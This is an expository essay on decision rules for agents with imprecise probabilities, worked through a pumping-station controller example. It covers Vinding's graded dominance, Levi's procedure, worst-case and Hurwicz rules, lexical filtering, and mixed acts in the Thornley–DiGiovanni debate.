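A and B each have a midpoint of 50 and a half-width of 25. C has a midpoint of 40 and no width, and N has a midpoint of 38 and a half-width of 7. A is therefore better than C to degree 10/25, or 0.4, and better than N to degree 12/32, or 0.375. The same figures hold for B, and C is better than N to degree 0.29. Between A and B the degree is 0. (A leads N by more than it leads C, yet to a lower degree, because N's own spread enlarges the divisor. The degree is no measure of how much the agent stands to gain.)

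Vinding objects to maximality because a single distribution can block a preference between two acts. If an act's expected gain over doing nothing ranges from a tiny loss to a million, maximality treats the act and doing nothing as incomparable. A tiny piece of evidence that rules out the loss then makes the act strictly preferred. The same jump occurs in the station example if p ranges from 0.49 to 0.75. Repair A beats repair B over almost all of that range and loses by only 2 at p = 0.49, but maximality keeps both open. If the lower end rises to 0.51, A dominates B. The degree changes much less, from 0.92 to 1.

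An agent still needs a rule for choosing an act based on these degrees. Vinding suggests wagering on strategies in proportion to their justification, which works for a donor who can divide a budget. A pump controller cannot carry out 40% of a valve replacement, so its designer has to set a cutoff. If the cutoff rejects every act that another act beats to any positive degree, it eliminates C and N and leaves the two repairs.

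### The charge of arbitrariness

The obvious objection is that ranking by midpoints brings back the precision that the credal set was meant to avoid. The station has only two states, so the midpoint of an act's range is its expected utility at the middle of the interval, and the controller ranks the acts exactly as if it had assumed p = 0.5. The bonus of 1 for A, which left the repairs incomparable under maximality, would settle the choice under midpoint ranking, to degree 0.02.

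Vinding replies that maximality is no less arbitrary, because its verdicts can depend on exactly where the edge of the set lies, and the evidence rarely fixes the edge. He defends the midpoint because it favours neither end and minimises the greatest possible error. He also allows that other graded rules may be better, and that a vague edge should produce a vague degree.

DiGiovanni, a judge of the competition for which Vinding wrote, doubted that this concession leaves enough. If the ends of the range are very vague, the degree may be too vague to show which act it favours. Another judge expected that to be the usual case in practice. In the station example, if each end of the interval could be off by 0.05, the degree to which A is better than C lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so A stays ahead. The degree to which A is better than B lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so neither is clearly ahead. If the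 ends could be off by more than 0.1, A's lead over C is no longer secure either. A controller with decent failure records may well know the ends to within 0.1, but someone estimating the effects of a donation on the distant future, the case DiGiovanni has in mind, almost certainly does not.

The judges also object that the formula violates independence, the principle that consequences common to both acts should not affect the choice between them. Vinding himself gives an example with a four-cornered credal set. One act is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 at the corners, and the other is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2, so the first is better to degree 0.5. If a background prospect worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 is added to both acts, the ranges become −2 to 0 for the first and −1 to 1 for the second, so the second is better to degree 0.5.

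Vinding answers that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking, and that an agent might reasonably care about the range of the total outcome. This answer is weak for a pump controller, because its choice of repair could depend on whether the designer had included an unrelated pump elsewhere on the network in the calculation. The reversal needs at least three states, so it can't arise in the station example. One judge would rather take the midpoint of the differences between two acts, which removes the background first. In Vinding's example, the acts then tie with or without the background. But this rule can produce cycles, in which each act loses to another.

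A participant in the same discussion objected to any grading of a credal set's members. On this view, the set has several members only because the evidence is incomplete, and each member is one admissible way of completing it. No member is more central or more plausible than another, so an agent can use only what they all agree on, and Hill's models assume extra structure without justifying it. Vinding finds it odd that an agent could separate plausible distributions from implausible ones but make no finer distinction. Whether the members can be graded may depend on the system. An interval estimated from failure records has a graded structure, because the same records yield a narrower interval at a lower confidence level, but an interval that merely spans two experts' conflicting opinions may have none.

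### When a tie-breaker is still needed

Narrowing is enough when it leaves only one act and would still leave that act if the designer's added input changed by as much as the evidence allows. The low-stakes choice of A passes this test if the service history keeps p above 0.5, since A is the only act left whenever the lower end of the interval is above 0.5. Choosing A because its extent is 0.3 and B's is 0.2 fails the test if the interval could as easily lie 0.1 lower.

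The designer cannot use extents or midpoints to choose between the repairs with the station's original interval. Replacing p by 1 − p swaps the expected utilities of A and B and leaves the interval unchanged, so any score that treats the two states alike gives both repairs the same value. The controller needs either a reason to think one fault is more likely, perhaps from a diagnostic, or a tie-breaker.

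The designer should choose the tie-breaker before deciding how far to narrow. Extents, a budget of two and Vinding's degrees with a zero cutoff all remove reduced flow from the list, as E-admissibility does, so a cautious tie-breaker can no longer select it.

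## Ranking the acts left open by a second criterion

When an agent's first criterion leaves several acts open, the agent can rank them by a second, such as how badly each act could turn out or whether the agent could undo it. A lexicographic procedure applies criteria in a fixed order and uses each later one only to choose among the acts still left open, much as a dictionary looks at second letters only when the first letters match. Words with the same first letter are tied on that letter, but the acts left open by a credal set are usually incomparable, and this difference causes most of the trouble with second criteria.

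### Levi's procedure

The best-known procedure of this kind is Levi's. It has two steps:

1. Keep the acts that have the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set (E-admissibility).
2. Find the security level of each act kept, and choose an act with the highest level.

"Security level" can mean an act's worst possible outcome or its lowest expected utility over the credal set. Levi mostly uses the second meaning, so step 2 applies the worst-case rule to a shortened list. He calls the acts that pass both steps S-admissible.

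His own example has two gambles and the option of refusing both. The first gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Refusing pays nothing. The agent's probability for the hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1. At every probability in that range, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least $5, so refusing is never best and step 1 removes it. The two gambles then tie at a security level of −$45. Refusing has a higher security level, $0, but step 2 compares only the options left after step 1. If the agent can only take the first gamble or refuse, step 1 keeps both options and step 2 selects refusing.

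An agent following Levi therefore gambles when it has two gambles to choose from and refuses when it has one. This breaks what economists call property α, which requires an act chosen from a large menu to remain a permissible choice from any smaller menu that contains it. Levi accepts the result. Taking the first gamble from the larger menu does not commit the agent to the view that gambling is better than refusing, because its probabilities support no such view, so it can later refuse without contradicting itself.

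Levi also denies that step 2 is a form of pessimism. The agent has already used everything it believes about the probabilities, and looking at security levels does not make the bad cases more probable. A concern for security is a secondary part of the agent's values. He does not require this concern and allows other second criteria, provided E-admissibility comes first.

Walley also allowed the worst-case rule as a second step after maximality. Levi points out that maximality then makes no difference, because the agent chooses the same act it would have chosen by applying the worst-case rule to the whole menu. If g has a higher expected utility than f under every distribution in a closed set, g's lowest expected utility is also higher than f's. The act with the best worst case is therefore never dominated. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made the worst-case rule compulsory. Their rule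 ranks all acts in a single order and so satisfies property α, which they counted as an advantage over Levi's procedure.

A person may welcome Levi's freedom to choose a second criterion, but a programmer has to settle on one in advance. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013) raised this problem in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper from the early years of AI research on uncertainty. They observed that the worst-case rule, minimising regret and balancing optimism against pessimism are each inappropriate in some situations, and that nobody had said which method suits which situation. They thought taking a vote among the criteria would be ad hoc.

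### The station under several second criteria

The choice of act at the pumping station, where p runs from 0.25 to 0.75, depends heavily on the second criterion. Maximality leaves all four acts open. Their lowest expected utilities are 40 for reduced flow (C), 31 for doing nothing (N) and 25 for either repair, so the worst-case rule picks C.

E-admissibility leaves only the two repairs, A and B. The worst-case rule cannot separate them because each has a minimum expected value of 25. They also tie if "security" means the worst possible outcome, since either repair yields 0 if the fault is elsewhere. Levi's procedure therefore does not give this controller a decision.

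A preference for reversible acts separates the repairs and selects B, the recalibration. Applied after maximality, the same preference removes A but leaves B, C and N if the controller can also end reduced flow or inaction at any time.

Another common criterion, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each act's worst and best expected utility. With a weight of w on the worst, the scores are:

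- A and B: 25w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 50w
- C: 40
- N: 31w + 45(1 − w) = 45 − 14w

The repairs rank first when w is below 0.7, and C does when w is above 0.7. N never ranks first. A designer who accepts any weight between 0.6 and 0.8 has not decided whether the controller should repair something or reduce the flow. A designer who settles on 0.6 still needs a way to choose between A and B.

Levi's change of mind between menus also occurs at the station. Suppose the recalibration tool breaks, so B is unavailable. C is still never best, but only narrowly, since at every p either A or N is worth at least 40.6. Step 1 keeps A and N, and step 2 picks N because its minimum is 31 and A's is 25. If a regulation then forbids doing nothing, only A and C remain. Each is best at some p, and step 2 picks C. So the controller is undecided between the two repairs when all four acts are available, does nothing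 when it loses one of the repairs, and reduces the flow when it also loses the option of doing nothing. Levi's answer, that none of these choices expresses a preference, is consistent, but it may not reassure an operator who has to predict what the controller will do.

Loui and colleagues prefer to keep expected utility as the only criterion and narrow the probabilities until it singles out an act. Their agent holds a series of credal sets, each based on assumptions with a higher risk of error than the last, and uses the first set that settles the choice. If that set's risk of error is too high for the decision at hand, the agent reaches no verdict. When a bet pays 20 to 1, for example, they would not rely on assumptions with an error of 0.05 or more.

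In one example, a forager finds a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if the berry is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth −10 if the forager later gets hungry and 0 otherwise. Four earlier berries were all good, and the forager got hungry on three of fourteen trips. At 99% confidence, the probability that the berry is good lies between 0.35 and 1, so the expected value of eating it is between about −16 and 10, while that of leaving it is between −5.5 and 0. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle the choice. At 75% confidence, the expected value of eating is at least 0 and that of leaving is at most −1.5, so the forager eats.

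Hill's rule requires more confidence when more is at stake. Loui and colleagues also use the odds to limit the error they tolerate, but within that limit their agent accepts weaker evidence when stronger evidence doesn't settle the choice. If the error were tolerable, a controller at the station who followed their rule would rely on the weak evidence from the service history and irreversibly replace the valve, because that evidence gives the first range that leaves only one act.

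### Completing unanimous verdicts with the worst case

Many second criteria are available, and Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give an argument that singles out the worst-case rule. They describe an agent by two rankings of acts. The first contains only the preferences that the agent could convince others are right. Like Bewley's preferences, it requires agreement among all the distributions in the credal set, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second contains the preferences the agent will act on, and it has to rank every pair. These preferences need only meet a lower standard, that nobody can convince the agent they are wrong.

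Two axioms connect the rankings:

- **Consistency:** if the first ranking places f at least as high as g, so does the second.
- **Default to Certainty:** if the first ranking does not place an act g at least as high as a sure payoff x, the second ranking places x strictly above g.

The first ranking must also satisfy standard axioms, including independence, which says that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportion never changes their order. The second ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions all hold exactly when the second ranking orders acts by their lowest expected utility over the credal set.

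In the valve replacement example, A is worth at least 25 at every p in the interval, so the first ranking places it at least as high as a sure 25, and by Consistency the second does too. But A is worth only 25 at p = 0.25, so the first ranking does not place it at least as high as a sure 26. By Default to Certainty, the second ranking therefore puts the sure 26 above A. The same holds for any other sure amount above 25, so in the second ranking A is worth exactly 25, its worst case. By the same argument, N is worth 31, and C, which is certain, is worth 40.

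Gilboa and colleagues give another version of the theorem with a weaker axiom, Caution, which requires the second ranking to place the sure payoff at least as high as g, but not strictly above it. The second ranking must also place f at least as high as g whenever f's outcome is at least as good in every state, and mixing both acts with the same sure payoff must leave their order unchanged. They do not require full independence, because mixing two uncertain acts can remove the uncertainty. Half of A combined with half of B pays 50 whichever part is faulty, while half of A combined with half of A is still A, so an agent that ranks A and B equally may reasonably prefer the first combination.

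The proof is only as persuasive as the preference for certainty it assumes, and Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency. A is worth more than 26 over 98% of the interval, and nearly three times as much at the top. Default to Certainty still requires ranking a sure 26 above A because of the bottom 2%. The theorem gives a designer who would not choose a sure 26 over A no reason to accept the worst-case rule.

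Without Caution, the remaining axioms allow the agent to apply the worst-case rule to only part of the credal set. At the station, using only the range from 0.45 to 0.55 would give each repair a value of 45 and put both ahead of reduced flow. If the second ranking also satisfies full independence, that part is a single distribution, the agent's best guess. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises the model to an agent that considers several ways of completing its preferences. The agent's attitude to these candidate criteria affects how it combines them, so the designer has to specify that attitude too.

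### An agent built on the worst case

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* offers some evidence about what the worst-case rule does in a working system. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. The agent keeps a set of models and computes each candidate policy's expected reward under every model. It follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest, then observes the result and updates the models. The agent uses the worst-case rule as its main rule and breaks any remaining ties uniformly at random.

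In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, even in response to what the agent did. Either lever could be the better one, so they are incomparable. The agent always pulled the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, and some of these did worse in their worst cases. The comparison is weak because, as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second lever.

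In the other lever experiment, one lever paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying lever also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The results below compare it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the act with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than the best policy for its world.

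| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The worst-case rule protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it did no better than using a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The better lever yields 0.4 more per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse lever. In return, the agent avoided a catastrophe that the Bayesian agent suffered in 1.5% of cases. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the designer weighs a loss of 1,000 against the smaller gains.

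These were small problems with a few models and no lasting state, and the paper presents the agent as a proof of concept. The experiments do not test the worst-case rule as a second criterion, because no other rule shortened the list of acts first.

### Lexical filtering

The criteria so far mostly reuse the utilities that produced the incomparability, but a 2026 proposal called lexical filtering adds different values. Its author wrote it for impartial altruists of the kind DiGiovanni describes, whose beliefs leave most acts incomparable. Such a person may also care about virtue or beauty, but not enough to give up any welfare for them. They can use these lesser values to choose between acts that they can't compare by welfare.

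The agent lists its values in order of importance, each with its own utility function. At rank i, one act beats another if its expected utility on that value is at least as high under every distribution in the credal set and strictly higher under at least one. Write M₀ for the full menu. The procedure then computes

Mᵢ = the acts in Mᵢ₋₁ that no other act in Mᵢ₋₁ beats at rank i,

and continues until it has used every rank. (Because an act can win while tying under some distributions, the first rank also removes options such as the harsher recalibration, as Bales's remedy does.)

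Moving to the next value when acts are incomparable needs defending, because ordinary lexicographic utility theory moves on only when two acts are exactly equal. The author argues that the agent still cares about its second value, and that the first value gives it no reason to ignore the second. Moving on can never select an act that is worse on the first value than an available alternative under every distribution, because the comparison on the first value has already removed all such acts.

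This is true, but the lesser value then has a lot of influence. Suppose the station's second value is saving the maintenance crew's time, and the designer would not give up any expected utility for it. If replacing the valve takes one hour and recalibrating the sensor takes two, the one-hour difference decides between A and B, even though the choice could change expected utility by 50 units. The best reply is that the controller's beliefs do not indicate which repair would gain those 50 units.

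### How the choice can depend on the menu

The author gives two examples in which lexical filtering behaves oddly. In both, the credal set has two distributions, and each table cell shows an act's expected utility under the first, then the second.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Second value | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | −1, −1 |

With all three acts available, Z beats Y on the first value, since 1 is more than 0 and 2 is more than 1. X is incomparable with both, so only X and Z are compared on the second value. X beats Z there, 0 to −1, and the agent chooses X. If Z is unavailable, X and Y are incomparable on the first value, and Y wins on the second, 5 to 0. Removing Z therefore changes the agent's choice from X to Y, even though the agent did not choose Z when it was available.

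The other example produces a cycle.

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Second value | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

K and L are incomparable on the first value, and K wins on the second. L and M are also incomparable on the first value, and L wins on the second. But M beats K on the first value, 1 to 0 under both distributions, so the second value never comes into play. The agent chooses K over L, L over M and M over K. With all three available, M removes K, and L then beats M. (A cycle of this kind exposes an agent to losses through a sequence of trades.)

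Both problems can arise at the pumping station when p runs from 0.35 to 0.65. On the first value, expected utility, B then beats N at every p, and every other pair is incomparable. Suppose the second value is again the crew's time, and that N takes no time, A one hour, B two hours and C three. With all four acts available, B rules out N, and the controller chooses A because it takes the least time of those left. If the recalibration tool breaks, B is unavailable, so nothing rules out N and the controller does nothing. In choices between two acts, it chooses N over A and A over B because they take less time, but B over N because B has higher expected utility.

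The underlying cause is that incomparability is not transitive. N is incomparable with A, and A with B, but B is better than N. The second value therefore decides some comparisons and the first value decides others, and the two may conflict. A second value that acted only on exact ties would never conflict with the first, because exact equality is transitive.

With p from 0.25 to 0.75, the cycle disappears, because every pair is incomparable and the crew's time decides all of them. The controller then does nothing whenever it can. A very wide credal set makes this tie-breaker consistent because the first value no longer affects the choice. The inconsistencies arise at intermediate widths, where the credal set settles some pairs but not others.

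A designer can rule out these failures after maximality by choosing a complete ranking that never contradicts a verdict of the first criterion. The worst-case rule qualifies, as do the weighted average and a best guess. But any such ranking makes the first step redundant, for the reason Levi gave about the worst-case rule. The act it ranks highest is never dominated, so the agent could apply it to the whole menu and get the same result. Saving the crew's time, by contrast, can contradict the first criterion, and that is why the first step makes a difference. (With E-admissibility first, even the worst-case rule depends on the menu, as it did when the station lost its recalibration tool.)

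The author accepts both failures as direct drawbacks of the proposal and defends them differently. The intuition behind property α is that irrelevant options should make no difference, but in the first example Z is relevant even though the agent never chooses it, because it is the reason the agent rejects Y. A single failure of this kind also cannot make the agent worse off by its first value, because the acts it switches between are incomparable or equal on that value. The cycle is more serious, since a series of swaps can leave the agent worse off by its first value. The author answers that the agent should evaluate whole plans. Removing the cycle would mean rejecting one of the three pairwise choices, each of which follows from the idea that a lesser value may settle a choice that a greater one leaves open.

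The defence of the first example explains the pattern better than it justifies it. At the station, the recalibration does matter, because it is better than doing nothing. But when the controller learns that the tool is broken, it learns nothing about whether replacing the valve is better than doing nothing, and it still switches from replacing the valve to doing nothing.

A reader of the proposal raised a different point. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the view that the effects of their acts fade out within about a century, and can tell which acts are best on that view. If considering welfare under all their beliefs doesn't settle the choice, why should they turn to beauty before considering welfare on the assumption that this view is true? The author replied that the view is a belief about the world, so the credal set already takes account of it, and that putting some beliefs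 ahead of others would require an order that a plain credal set does not contain. This is true of a plain credal set, but Loui and colleagues, like Hill, assume that the agent has such an order. An agent with that order could use its narrower beliefs to choose between acts before turning to its lesser values.

### Whether security is a harmless addition

Levi presents security as a modest supplement to expected utility, used only where expected utility does not settle the choice. The philosopher Katie Steele discussed this claim in 2007 in connection with Ellsberg's urn. She finds a lexicographic rule like Levi's very plausible, but argues that dropping the requirement that an agent rank every pair of acts is not its only departure from expected utility theory.

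The urn shows a possible further departure from expected utility theory. The probability of red is one third, and the probability of blue runs from 0 to two thirds. Each winning bet pays 100. A bet on red and a bet on blue are each best under some distribution. Their lowest expected values are 33 for red and 0 for blue, so Levi's procedure selects red. A bet on "not red" is worth 67 under every distribution, while a bet on "not blue" is worth between 33 and 100, so the procedure selects "not red". Many people make these choices. But "not blue" is the bet on red, and "not red" the bet on blue, with an extra prize of 100 for drawing yellow. Adding the same prize to both bets therefore reverses the choice, which violates the independence axiom.

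Levi can answer that no preference has changed, because the bets are incomparable in both choices and the axiom governs preferences. Levi says a rational agent may ignore security, and this answer works best for an agent that is free to do so. But a controller programmed with the security rule applies it every time, so the reversal becomes a regular part of its behaviour.

Background payoffs can also affect the choice in the pump example. Suppose the controller can choose only between A and C, and p again runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Levi's procedure selects C, because C's lowest expected utility is 40 and A's is 25. Now suppose an insurer will pay 60 if the sensor turns out to be faulty, whatever the controller does. The policy adds 45 to each act at p = 0.25 and 15 at p = 0.75. A's lowest expected utility rises to 70 and C's only to 55, so the controller switches to A and replaces the valve.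 The difference between the acts is still the same at every p. The insurance covers the case in which A does badly, so someone who cares about the worst overall result has a reason to switch. But the choice then depends on which background payoffs the designer includes, as it does under Vinding's formula.

### Checking a second criterion

A designer should first run the criterion on the controller's own decision problems and count how often it returns exactly one act. At the station, the worst-case rule fails this test if it is applied after E-admissibility. This failure may go unnoticed because software that receives a tie will still take some action.

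Menu-dependence is also easy to test when there are few acts. Four acts make eleven menus of two or more, and a program can run the whole procedure on each. It should look for an act that wins on one menu and loses on a smaller menu containing it, and for cycles in the choices between pairs. A designer may tolerate some of these results, particularly if the menu never changes in operation. If the menu can change because tools break or permissions lapse, each switch in the chosen act needs a reason an operator would accept.

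The criterion also needs a justification that does not just repeat the first one. For example, if reversibility is valuable because the controller can correct a mistaken recalibration and then try the valve, that benefit is a consequence of choosing B and belongs in B's utility. Adding 5 to B's utility for this reason would raise its range to between 30 and 80 and leave B incomparable with A. Using the benefit again as a tie-breaker would count it twice and let a gain of 5 settle a choice in which up to 50 may be at stake. The designer could instead argue that operators should be able to overrule the controller after it has acted, even if this does not improve the expected result. That reason favours B over A whatever the value of p.

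## Choosing at random among the acts left open

A designer who wants operators to be able to overrule the controller has a reason to favour recalibration (B). If the designer has no reason to favour either repair, the software can draw a random number to choose between them.

The controller may choose at random because it has to do something and nothing favours A or B. Random choice then only breaks the tie, as alphabetical order would, and nobody claims that it improves the expected result. But the designer can also treat the random choice as a separate option, called a mixed act, and compare its expected utility with those of the other acts. Adding mixed acts to the available options changes which of the other acts are worth considering.

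### What a coin toss is worth

Suppose the controller replaces the valve (A) with probability q and otherwise recalibrates the sensor (B). At a given p, this plan has an expected utility of

100pq + 100(1 − p)(1 − q).

With a fair coin, q is 0.5, and the expression becomes 50p + 50 − 50p, which equals 50 for every p. The toss therefore always beats reduced flow (C) by 10. It beats doing nothing (N) by 5 at p = 0.25 and by 19 at p = 0.75. The toss beats both C and N throughout the interval, while no single act in the original menu beats either one throughout.

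The coin does not have to be fair. The plan is worth 75 − 50q at p = 0.25 and 25 + 50q at p = 0.75. Across the whole interval, it beats C when q is between 0.3 and 0.7 and beats N when q is between 0.12 and 0.6, so it beats both when q is between 0.3 and 0.6. No mixture of A and B beats either A or B across the whole interval, because A is worth 75 at one end and B is worth 75 at the other.

Howard Raiffa used the same device in 1961 in reply to Ellsberg. An agent guessing the colour of an unseen ball, drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, can toss a fair coin and call red on heads and black on tails. The guess then has a known, even chance of being right whatever the urn contains. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, tossing a coin to choose between betting on blue and betting on yellow wins with probability one third, the same as a bet on red.

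Raiffa's device works only if subjects are free to choose either colour and have to go through with the bet selected by the coin toss. Ellsberg's subjects may not have met either condition, and in the questions that compared one urn with another, the experimenter had already fixed the colour. The same conditions apply to the controller, which can no longer toss a coin between the repairs if the recalibration tool breaks.

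The toss also removes only the uncertainty about p. The controller still gets either 100 or 0, whereas C gives it 40 for certain. If the payoffs are utilities, they already include any dislike of risk, and an expected 50 is better than a sure 40. If they are instead megalitres of water delivered to a town that needs 40, the designer should not use the toss.

Allowing mixed acts changes which act the cautious rules select. Among the four original acts, the worst-case rule chose C. The fair coin has a lowest expected utility of 50, higher than that of any other mixture, so the rule now selects it. Levi's procedure, which left the repairs tied, also selects the coin. At p = 0.5 the coin ties for best with A and B, so it passes the E-admissibility step, and its lowest expected utility is twice theirs.

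### The general result

If an act is not best under any distribution in the credal set, then some mixed act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. This result comes from game theory, where Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved (Lemma 3) that a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponent exactly when no mixed strategy does better against everything the opponent might do. His proof covers two players with finitely many strategies. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extended it to any number of players and to compact strategy sets, such as the settings of a dial that turns smoothly between two end stops.

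To apply the lemma to a credal set, we can suppose that an opponent picks p from the set to minimise the controller's gain over N. If the opponent picks first, the controller chooses whichever repair is better at that p, and its gain is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 12. By the minimax theorem for games of this kind, the controller can guarantee the same gain when it commits first, provided it may randomise. It does this by replacing the valve with probability 0.36. This plan is worth 64 − 28p, which is 12 more than N at every p.

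The result requires an agent that maximises expected utility, a finite or compact set of acts, and a closed and convex credal set. Convexity matters in practice because a designer might list two experts' opinions and leave out the values between them. Suppose the set contains only p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and reduced flow is worth 55 instead of 40. Reduced flow is then best at neither value, but no mixture of the repairs beats it at both, because a mixture is worth more than 55 at p = 0.25 only if q is below 0.4, and at p = 0.75 only if q is above 0.6.

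Troffaes proves the converse, that no mixed act beats an E-admissible act under every distribution in the credal set. Under a distribution that makes the act best, no other act has a higher expected value, so no average of other acts does either. When mixed acts are available, maximality therefore keeps exactly the acts that are best under at least one distribution, as E-admissibility does. In his coin example, maximality kept a gamble that pays 2.35 either way, but choosing one of the other gambles with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8 has an expected value of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

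The gain from mixing can be tiny. If the recalibration tool breaks, only A, C and N remain, and C is still never the best act. A plan that replaces the valve with probability 0.22 and otherwise does nothing is always better than C, but only by about 0.6. An operator would have to accept a 22% chance of an irreversible act for that gain, and a small error in the payoffs could turn the gain into a loss. Before ruling out an act because a mixture is better, a designer should check the size of the difference.

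### Which acts go into the draw

A programmer told to make the controller "choose at random among the acts left open" may well apply maximality to the four pure acts and draw uniformly from those that survive. All four survive, so each gets a probability of one quarter, and the draw is worth 48 − 7p, which is 46.25 at p = 0.25 and 42.75 at p = 0.75. This is worse than the fair coin between A and B at every p, by between 3.75 and 7.25.

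This uniform draw is better than both C and N at every p. Yet half the time it selects C or N, and the controller would do better to draw again than to perform the selected act. Applying E-admissibility first avoids this because it leaves only the repairs to draw from.

A uniform draw also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the menu lists the valve replacement twice, once for each of two suppliers, a uniform draw over the repairs replaces the valve with probability two thirds, even though the repairs themselves are the same. The plan is then worth 41.7 at p = 0.25, where N is worth 45, so it no longer beats doing nothing across the whole range of p. The designer should assign the probabilities directly instead of giving every menu entry an equal chance.

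### Thornley's argument from mixed acts

In August 2026, the philosopher Elliott Thornley used mixed acts to argue against DiGiovanni's conclusion that an impartial person has no reason to prefer any decision to any other. His essay won the competition that Vinding also entered.

Thornley imagines having so little evidence about a proposition X that its probability ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 if X is false, or save one life for sure. Neither bet is better than saving one life under every distribution, because each saves less than one life in expectation at one end of the range. Still, choosing to save one life seems wrong. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets saves 50 lives in expectation under every distribution.

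DiGiovanni holds that you may prefer one act to another only if you can in some sense expect that you would give it the higher expected value after ideal reflection. Thornley takes you to have that expectation exactly when all the distributions agree, and he assumes that the expectation is enough to justify the preference. You are then justified in preferring the coin toss to the sure life, so some preferences are justified after all. If an act is not best under any distribution, then by Pearce's lemma some mixture beats it under all of them, so you are justified in preferring that mixture to the act.

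Dissent works in favour of other acts. If an act is uniquely best under some distribution, that distribution ranks it above every rival, including every mixture, so you are never justified in preferring a rival. Thornley concludes that choosing an act that is best nowhere is wrong and that choosing one that is uniquely best somewhere is permissible. This is close to E-admissibility, though he leaves open the status of acts that only ever tie for best. (He ends by advising people to pick a distribution and maximise expected value under it.)

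Thornley thinks the rule excludes a great deal. His example is giving $5 to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. For that to be the best available act, someone reflecting on the choice would have to come to favour it over giving $4.99 and over giving $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection alone could lead them to do so. A reader replied that the three gifts might tie, in which case the $5 gift could still be joint best, and Thornley accepted the correction. Similarly, an act worth exactly 50 at the pumping station would never be uniquely best, but it would tie with both repairs at p = 0.5, and no mixture would beat it.

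He now asks whether reflection could lead you to judge an act at least joint best, which he admits is much harder to answer. A donor who can't list the alternatives may not be able to answer it at all. A controller with a list of the available acts and a specified credal set can answer it directly using Utkin and Augustin's linear programs.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that being best under one distribution is weak support for an act that may be terrible under another. In the station example, B is uniquely best at p = 0.25 but 50 worse than A at p = 0.75. Clifton would not want such support to override other moral views that favour a different act. Thornley agrees that, once those views count too, an act that is not best under any distribution may be permissible overall. The judges found the winning essays promising but said they had not significantly changed their minds.

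### After the coin lands

Clifton also objected to the preference for the toss. Suppose the controller prefers a toss between A and B to C, and the coin comes up heads. Going ahead now means replacing the valve (A), which is incomparable with C. After tails, it would mean recalibrating (B), which is also incomparable with C. The controller therefore prefers the toss to C while knowing that, however the coin lands, it will not prefer going ahead to C. Clifton thinks that no rule should require this, but he offers no repair and expects that any repair would have drawbacks.

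Thornley answers that rejecting the preference means giving up one of his premises about unanimity, dissent and justification, each of which he thinks DiGiovanni accepts. He also offers a possible counterexample in which tossing a coin matters for fairness. If either Amy or Bobby could receive a benefit, you might be indifferent about who gets it but prefer a toss to giving it to Bobby outright. The example shows that preferring a mixture to its parts need not be irrational. But fairness explains the preference in this case, and fairness is not a consideration when choosing between a valve and a sensor.

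Thornley himself points out a stranger consequence. Suppose the controller also has a poorer flow setting that is certain to be worth 39, which is less than C. A plan with a 90% chance of using the poorer setting and a 5% chance of making each repair is worth 40.1 at every p. The controller must prefer this plan to C, even though it will probably end up using the only act it knows is worse than C.

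His best answer is that he does not recommend tossing the coin. He uses mixed acts only to show that C is a bad choice, and his rule then permits choosing A or B directly. A mixed act can never be uniquely best, since under any distribution one of its components does at least as well. This protects his rule from the objection, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the controller to toss the coin because the toss is worth 50 at every p.

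How serious the problem is for that designer depends on the decision rule. E-admissibility still permits A after heads, so the controller can carry out the plan without breaking its own rule. Under the worst-case rule, a controller that gets heads tosses again, because a fresh toss has a lowest expected utility of 50 and A has one of only 25. It keeps tossing and never repairs anything. If it is allowed only one toss, it abandons the repair and reduces the flow, so it ends up with 40 instead of 50. A controller that uses the worst-case rule therefore has to treat the result of the toss as binding.

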